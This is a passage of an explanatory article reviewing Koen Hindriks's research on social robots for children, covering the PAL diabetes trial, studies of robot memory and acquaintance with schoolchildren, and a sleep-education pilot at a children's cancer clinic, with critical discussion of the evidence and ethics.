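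For the third version, the team added the coins, more games and the goals linked to everyday achievements, and ran a randomized trial. They planned to recruit 60 children, but one hospital closed its children's diabetes clinic before the trial began. Of the children who took part, 24 used PAL for three months and 25 received their usual care. The two main outcomes listed in Onderzoek met mensen, the Dutch register of medical research, are diabetes knowledge and blood glucose, including HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over the past few months.

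PAL had no effect on HbA1c or on the share of glucose readings in the healthy range. Knowledge (p = 0.05) and children's self-care scores (p = 0.01) rose more in the PAL group than in the waiting-list group. PAL also had an effect on children's diabetes-related quality of life (p = 0.02). The team found no effect on parents' stress and no significant effect on how far parents and children shared responsibility, which was the reason for starting the project.

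The positive results are weaker than they look. The result for knowledge is right at the usual significance threshold and would miss it after correcting for two main outcomes. Neerincx and colleagues report 30 degrees of freedom for all three positive results, which in a simple comparison of two groups corresponds to about 32 children. Roughly a third of the 49 children therefore seem to be missing from these analyses, although only one dropped out. If the missing children had lost interest in PAL, the results would overstate how well it worked.

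The groups were also unequal from the start. In the PAL group, 19 of 24 children had used an earlier version, compared with 9 of 25 in the waiting-list group. Random assignment would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred trials. The gap could have favoured either group, because experienced users may have been keener on the robot but may also have had less left to learn from it. The study measured self-care and quality of life with questionnaires, and families who had spent three months with PAL knew they were in the group that was supposed to improve.

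Even if the gains are real, the robot may have contributed little to them. Children met NAO only at the hospital visits at the beginning and end of the three months, and used the tablet in between. The PAL group also set personal goals with a health professional, which could help without any technology. Isolating the robot's effect would have required a third group with the same app and goals but no robot. Children who played more with the app knew more, but this may be because motivated children both play more and learn more.

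After the summer, both groups could use an improved version, PAL 3.5, for another three months. The former waiting-list group used the app more than the original PAL group had, and Blanson Henkemans and colleagues took this as a sign that the new version was more motivating. Novelty is at least as likely to explain the difference, because most of the waiting-list children had never used PAL before. Only 14 children used the app for the full six months.

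Neerincx and colleagues nevertheless answer "positively" when they ask whether PAL improves children's diabetes control and well-being. The trial gives some evidence that it improves well-being, but none that it improves control, if control means blood glucose. The project's final summary on CORDIS makes a weaker claim. It says that PAL "partially" supported children's needs for competence, autonomy and contact with others, and it describes the gain in self-care as subjective. Blanson Henkemans and colleagues suggest that longer use might improve glucose. That is possible, since habits take time to change, but the project started with this hope and had not confirmed it by the end.

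### After the project

At the closing event on 6 February 2019, the organisers called the results promising but said the next steps were to validate them and find a sustainable business model. The panel debated whether better knowledge and self-care would justify using PAL, or whether it needed to show clear medical benefits. One speaker argued that better self-care was a benefit in itself. This is a fair argument for an educational app, but less convincing for a system that needs a humanoid robot in each hospital, unless the robot adds something the app cannot.

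Children disliked entering their glucose and insulin by hand, so the PAL team left several planned diary functions out of the final version. It suggested taking the data directly from glucose meters and sensors, but this would require their manufacturers to share it. Neerincx and colleagues also wanted to connect PAL to hospital information systems and adapt it for children with asthma and older adults with type 2 diabetes.

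Neerincx and colleagues listed a full paper on the trial as forthcoming, as did Kaptein. Other researchers could still read PAL's design record in TU Delft's *PAL*, a set of wiki pages last edited in April 2023.

Research outside PAL also found that children welcome such robots. In *Acceptability of Robot Assistant in Management of Type 1 Diabetes in Children* (2016), 37 patients aged 6 to 16 met a humanoid robot at their clinic visits over three months, and overall acceptability was 86.7%. But children who like a robot may not keep using the system that comes with it. The children in PAL's second test also liked their robot, and most of them had stopped using the app within weeks.

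## How a robot should adapt to a person: Hindriks's views and the studies behind them

Hindriks described the problem behind PAL's second test before the test took place. In a December 2016 interview with TU Delft, he said that nearly everyone enjoys a first meeting with a robot and the second is still quite fun, but interest fades by the third because the robot can do so little. He was then working on a robot companion for children with cancer, who might stay on a ward for some time, so a robot that bored them after two days would be of no use.

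To reduce fear and stress, he planned for the robot to meet each child on arrival and keep them company in the playroom, bedroom and treatment room. It could read a story during a scan, or explain the treatment in a radiotherapy room where people could not stay. To keep children interested, he wanted the robot to remember what mattered to each of them. A child who liked dinosaurs would hear a dinosaur story at the next meeting, and the robot would not suggest a farm-animal game to a child who was too old for it.

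In May 2020 Hindriks put the idea more generally, telling Innovation Origins that researchers still often programmed robots' behaviour in advance. He wanted the robot to adapt to people's wishes and questions so that people would not have to adapt too much to the robot. He called this the biggest challenge of the moment, although a few sentences later he said that making robots work with groups was perhaps the biggest. The studies below all concern one child at a time.

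### How a robot and a child get acquainted

A robot needs to know something about a child before it can adapt to them, and Mike Ligthart of VU Amsterdam led the research on how it might learn this. *Getting acquainted* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022) describes two experiments in which Dutch schoolchildren each met NAO once. The team tested the robot on healthy children first to avoid burdening patients. The main measure was self-disclosure, or how much children told the robot about themselves, because people usually become close by exchanging personal information.

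In the smaller experiment, 30 children aged 8 to 10 told the robot their favourite pet, sport, colour and so on, while a researcher posing as a student observer secretly chose its replies. For half the children, the robot always claimed to have the same favourite and added a short made-up anecdote. For the other half, it told similar anecdotes without claiming to share the favourite, and one time in five it preferred something else. The team expected children to say more to the robot with its own tastes, but they made a median of 10 statements to it and 13 to the robot that always agreed. Children whose robot always agreed also felt more similar to it, but did not enjoy the conversation more. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review of earlier research, also reports that similarity helps children to bond with robots. The team treated this experiment as a pilot, and ten exchanges are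 too few to show how soon constant agreement becomes tiresome.

The larger experiment, with 75 children aged 8 to 11, tested adaptation to personality. Teachers rated how extraverted each child was, and the team gave NAO a lively style and a calm one. In the lively style, the robot spoke faster and louder and made larger, quicker gestures, much as Xu had varied speed and size to show mood. Half the children met the robot in the style meant to suit them, and the rest met it in the other style.

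Matching the robot's style to the child's personality had no effect. Both introverted and extraverted children told the calm robot more (about 27 statements, compared with 22) and gave it more personal answers. The children did not rate the lively robot as more extraverted, so the experiment can't show whether a match they noticed would have helped. It is also unclear why the calm style worked, because the team changed ten settings together. One of them made the calm robot wait longer for an answer, which alone could have led children to say more.

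No operator chose the replies in this experiment, so the robot could use only answers that its designers had predicted. It would ask about the child's favourite pet, pick out the word "dog", and then ask why. It waited for the child to stop talking but did not process the reason. If the robot failed twice to recognise an answer, the child could press a button on its foot.

The children therefore did much of the adapting. When asked how they would explain the robot to a classmate, 71 said to speak loudly and clearly and 62 said to wait for the beep. Speech recognition still failed in 27% of attempts. In another 71 cases, about 9% of the answers, the robot recognised the wrong word, and the children most often accepted the mistake and answered the next question as if it were true. A robot with a memory would store the error and bring it up at the next meeting. Ligthart and Hindriks had published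 results from this experiment in 2019, so Hindriks's remark in 2020 about people having to adapt to robots described something his own group had seen.

After the meeting, 48 of 72 children reported a more positive mood than before it, and 19 a less positive one. Ligthart and colleagues take the average increase as a sign that a relationship had begun. But the robot also danced and played a tickling game, and the study had no comparison group that did something else, so any enjoyable quarter of an hour might have had the same effect.

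### Five meetings with a robot that remembers

*Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022) tested the memory Hindriks had proposed in 2016. Forty-six children, nearly all aged 8 to 10, began a series of five conversations with NAO over two months, each about 15 minutes long. Three professional writers helped to prepare the dialogue as short blocks. Some blocks continued a story about the robot's training for the Robot Olympics, and others were small talk. A program in GOAL, Hindriks's own agent language, selected the next block.

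From the second meeting onwards, the robot used its memory about once a minute with 24 of the children. It called them by name, chose some topics to match their interests and referred to earlier answers. If a child had named purple and sheep as favourites, it might ask whether a purple sheep would be cool. It also greeted each of these children with a "secret handshake" that the two had made up. The other 22 children heard equally long but generic lines and got an ordinary wave.

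| Measure | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to continue after meeting 5 (median, 1 to 5) | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Closeness to the robot after meeting 5 (mean, 1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.41 |
| Sense of continuity between meetings (median, 1 to 5) | 4.75 | 3.50 |
| Children who smiled at the handshake or wave | 44% | 14% |

Children stayed interested longer than Hindriks had predicted, even when the robot had no memory. Scores in both groups stayed level for the first three meetings and then began to separate, perhaps because the continuing story gave all the children a reason to come back. By the fifth meeting, children whose robot had no memory were significantly less willing to continue (p = 0.007), a difference that would remain significant after correcting for testing all five meetings. The overall test of whether the two groups changed differently over time was not quite significant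 (p = 0.07), so the evidence that memory preserves interest is promising but not firm.

The result for closeness is statistically stronger but less encouraging. Ligthart and colleagues write that memory "fosters more closeness", yet closeness fell by more than half a point in both groups between the third and fifth meetings, though memory slowed the fall. They suggest that children may have rated an imagined friendship at first and the actual one later. This is plausible, but five meetings are too few to show where the scores would settle.

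Children did not tell the remembering robot more about themselves, and they did not feel significantly more similar to it. They did smile more, though a single person coded the smiles from video. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of memory, because the generic robot asked children what they liked and then ignored their answers. Some of the difference could come from children's disappointment at being forgotten. A third condition with a robot that never asked would be useful.

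Age may matter too. *Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations*, an earlier experiment by Leite, Pereira and Lehman at Disney Research, compared robots that carried information over from one conversation to the next with robots that did not. According to Ligthart and colleagues, children aged 7 to 10 showed more positive feeling when the robot used its memory, while those aged 4 to 6 showed more when it did not.

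*Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024), a later study co-authored by Hindriks, tested a much longer gap. A robot practised maths with 113 children at six schools in three sessions, then returned nine months later for a fourth. Personalization helped to sustain the relationship across the break, provided that children noticed the robot's references to what they had told it. Choosing topics to suit them did not make them more interested in the material, possibly because some of the stored information was out of date. This is a problem for the dinosaur story, because a child who likes dinosaurs at nine may have lost interest by ten, and a robot relying on old information would still be adapting to that interest.

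### A sleep lesson at the cancer clinic

The children in these experiments were healthy. Hindriks said in 2020 that his group was also looking at whether a robot could help children in hospital fall asleep. He and Ligthart later co-authored a related study with patients at the Princess Máxima Center, the Dutch children's cancer hospital. In *Interactive Education on Sleep Hygiene with a Social Robot* (van Bindsbergen, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2022), NAO played "Hero the Sleep Professor" for children aged 8 to 12. In a session of about ten minutes, with a parent present, the robot asked 14 questions and gave advice on bedtime routines, screens, worries, exercise, food and the bedroom. A tablet showed pictures and offered answers when speech recognition failed.

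It was a feasibility study, the kind run before a full trial to check whether families will take part, the equipment works in a busy clinic, and children can finish the session. The results were encouraging. Of 48 invited families, 28 took part, and every child completed the session, though the robot needed a restart in three cases. On average, children rated the session 8.6 out of 10 and parents rated it 8.0.

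The study also showed that the robot was far from working alone. Researchers had to help 50% of the time with questions that accepted any answer and 72% of the time with those that needed a specific one. Children learned quickly, and hardly any needed help by the last two questions. In 2016, Hindriks had said that one of his practical challenges was to have a robot he did not need to accompany. Van Bindsbergen and colleagues are undecided about whether that should be the goal. They found a researcher's presence essential, but they also note that an unsupervised robot in the waiting room would burden staff less.

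The study can't show that the robot improved anyone's sleep. Two weeks later, parents' ratings of their children's sleep habits had risen by 0.10 points on a six-point scale (p = 0.047). But there was no comparison group, the children already scored above 5 at the start, and they didn't need to have sleep problems to take part. Families also took home a magnet with the tips on it. Parents who have just filled in a questionnaire about bedtime and heard a talk on it may change their habits, or their answers, whoever gave the talk. To test the robot's own effect, a trial would have to compare it with a nurse or a leaflet giving the same advice. The researchers call for a larger study. Ligthart and colleagues wrote in 2022 that clinical trials were under way for the companion's original purpose, reducing stress.

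### What "adaptive" and "responsible" mean

Three months after the 2020 interview, Hindriks and 25 co-authors published *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), a plan for a large Dutch research programme. It defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that extends what people can do instead of replacing them, and calls for such systems to be collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. In one of its examples, a NAO robot works with a remedial teacher and a therapist to help a child with learning difficulties. The agenda matches what Hindriks says in his interviews, but with so many authors it is weak evidence of his own views.

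In the agenda's sense, an adaptive system keeps learning while people use it, because their preferences, tasks and surroundings change. The authors see a conflict with safety, since the system may change for the worse. They therefore want to limit what it can learn, and to keep a record of its changes so that people can trace why it made a particular decision.

By this standard, the robot in the memory study was barely adaptive. It filled gaps in sentences and chose between blocks of dialogue that people had written beforehand, and it never learned a new way to behave. It was therefore less flexible than Hindriks wanted, but an adult could check every line before a child heard it.

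"Responsible" means both that designers should take ethical, legal and social questions into account from the start and that the systems themselves should be able to reason about the consequences of their actions. Hindriks's work with children almost entirely concerns the first. In the memory study, for instance, the team kept to harmless topics such as food and animals, switched on the microphone only for answers, and entered children's names by hand so that the names did not go to Google, whose software processed the speech. PAL's rules on what a robot could tell parents served the same purpose.

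Akata and colleagues also imagine a robot dog that stays with a teenage leukaemia patient day and night, answers simple questions, passes medical ones to staff, and advises specialists on the patient's mood. In 2016 Hindriks had described a more modest role for robots. A member of staff with pedagogical training would be in the playroom, and in the bedroom the robot could alert the parents if a child needed a person. In 2020 he repeated that the robot was "not a replacement for a human being", but pointed out that worried parents can pass their stress on to a child and that a robot does not judge. VU Amsterdam's *Machines with social skills* similarly presents robots as assistants to teachers and care staff.

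### Empathy without friendship

Hindriks's statements about empathy seem to conflict. In 2016 he said that giving a robot "empathic capacity" would be a major breakthrough. VU Amsterdam's *Koen Hindriks in NEMO Kennislink* (2024), a short summary of an article on a Dutch popular-science site, reports his view that people cannot build an empathic relationship with a robot. According to the summary, he also thinks a robot will never really be a friend or teacher and should not be meant to become one.

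Hindriks's statements on empathy mostly reflect a distinction between empathic behaviour and an empathic relationship, not a change of mind. In 2016 he described a robot that would use cameras and other sensors to detect a child's state of mind and respond to it. A robot could do that without feeling anything, but an empathic relationship needs a partner who can feel. He already said then that it was "only" a robot, that it should not replace a human friend, and that children would have to learn what they were dealing with. He did become less hopeful about the behaviour, since the 2024 summary describes robots as still poor at recognising emotions.

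Hindriks's position on friendship seems to have shifted. In 2016 he talked about how a child and a robot might become friends and hoped that parents would be happy about it. In the memory study, he and his co-authors write that they want to create "a companionship", and they measure closeness by asking children about feelings of friendship. This is compatible with his 2024 view if friendship is treated as a means to another goal. Ligthart and colleagues say that their main goal is for children to keep using the robot so that they benefit from its support, and that they hope to achieve this through the relationship.

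Critics of companion robots often object that they deceive people by acting out affection they do not have, and this is a serious objection to treating friendship as a means. NAO told children that it shared their favourite things, whatever they chose, because this got them to talk. Ligthart and colleagues give a partial answer, which is that children generally know the robot's anecdotes are made up and play along, as they would with any story. Some of their interviews support this, since children who did not feel similar to the robot mostly cited differences between robots and people. But this does not settle whether children are deceived about the robot's affection, because a child can know that a robot has never owned a dog and still believe that it likes her.

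The objection is stronger when it does not depend on deception. A child may understand that NAO is a machine and still tell it private things because it is friendly and does not judge. Hindriks suggested in 2016 that people may be more honest with robots because a robot can do less with what it hears. A robot with a memory can do more with it, and so can anyone with access to the data. Ligthart and colleagues conclude that designers should make children comfortable disclosing more intimate things, since intimacy predicted a better relationship and the amount of talk did not. They add that researchers still have to establish how much intimacy is appropriate. The harmless topics in the memory study were a sensible safeguard, but encouraging more intimate disclosure would work against it.

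Children will feel friendship for a robot even if friendship is not the stated goal. Utrecht University's *A robot as a buddy in healthcare*, about Anouk Neerincx's doctoral research, has the quotation "Children really see it as a friend" in its title. Attachment does not require a humanlike robot. In *When Robots Become Family*, van der Hoeven reports a study in which 18 of 19 families still had a small owl-shaped reading robot four years after they received it, although the children had outgrown its books. Families keep old teddy bears too, so this may be harmless. A hospital robot, however, stays behind when the child goes home.

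Other researchers doubt that robots should imitate people. In NRC's *Pak me op, schop me weg* (2025), Maaike Bleeker, a professor of performance, science and technology at Utrecht, argues that humanlike robots raise expectations they can't meet, and that roboticists concentrate too much on speech and on movements that convey a specific message. Hindriks agrees about the expectations, but his method is closer to what Bleeker criticises. He said in 2020 that his group studies how people communicate and then tries to teach it to machines. He is more cautious in his papers with Ligthart, which use human friendship to work out what children might need from a robot but leave open whether the robot should meet those needs as a person would.

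### Flexible conversation and his recent positions

In May 2020 Hindriks hoped that within three years people would be able to talk to robots much more flexibly. He was right about language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 researchers were having university students talk repeatedly with a robot that ran on a language model. He had also hoped that robots would understand gestures and use their cameras to judge emotions better, but in 2024 he said that the improvement in judging emotions had not happened.

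We can't infer much about eight-year-olds from the students' conversations. A language model could respond to a child's reason for liking dogs, which the robot in the getting-acquainted experiment ignored. But it would not help if the microphone missed the answer, and speaking too softly or too early were among the children's most common mistakes. An adult also couldn't read the robot's sentences beforehand, as with a prepared script, because the model composes them during the conversation.

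Hindriks has recently been sceptical about robots in the home. According to VU Amsterdam's *The household robots are coming* (January 2026), published after a trade show full of promises about humanoid helpers, he finds the technology impressive but the timelines, costs and practicalities not yet convincing. This is consistent with his experience in 2016, when his hospital robot was held back by unreliable Wi-Fi and by dialogue that worked with one child but not with another. A robot also meets far more unexpected situations in a household than in a ten-minute lesson.

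Some of Hindriks's current work does not involve robots. His VU Amsterdam profile lists research on conversational AI for mental health, including how it might support reflection and changes in behaviour. He is tenth of the eleven authors on a survey of the subject, *Aligning Human-AI-Interaction Trust for Mental Health Support* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2026). They argue that researchers use "trustworthy" in different senses. AI researchers tend to test whether a system is robust, safe and explainable, while therapists care whether its responses are appropriate and empathic and whether people are better off in the long run. They propose considering trust in three layers, the people, the AI and the interaction between them, and find large gaps between what language researchers measure and what care requires.

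The same criticism applies to the studies with children. Smiles, closeness and willingness to continue are reasonable measures of whether a child likes a robot, but hospital staff would also want to know whether the child was less afraid.
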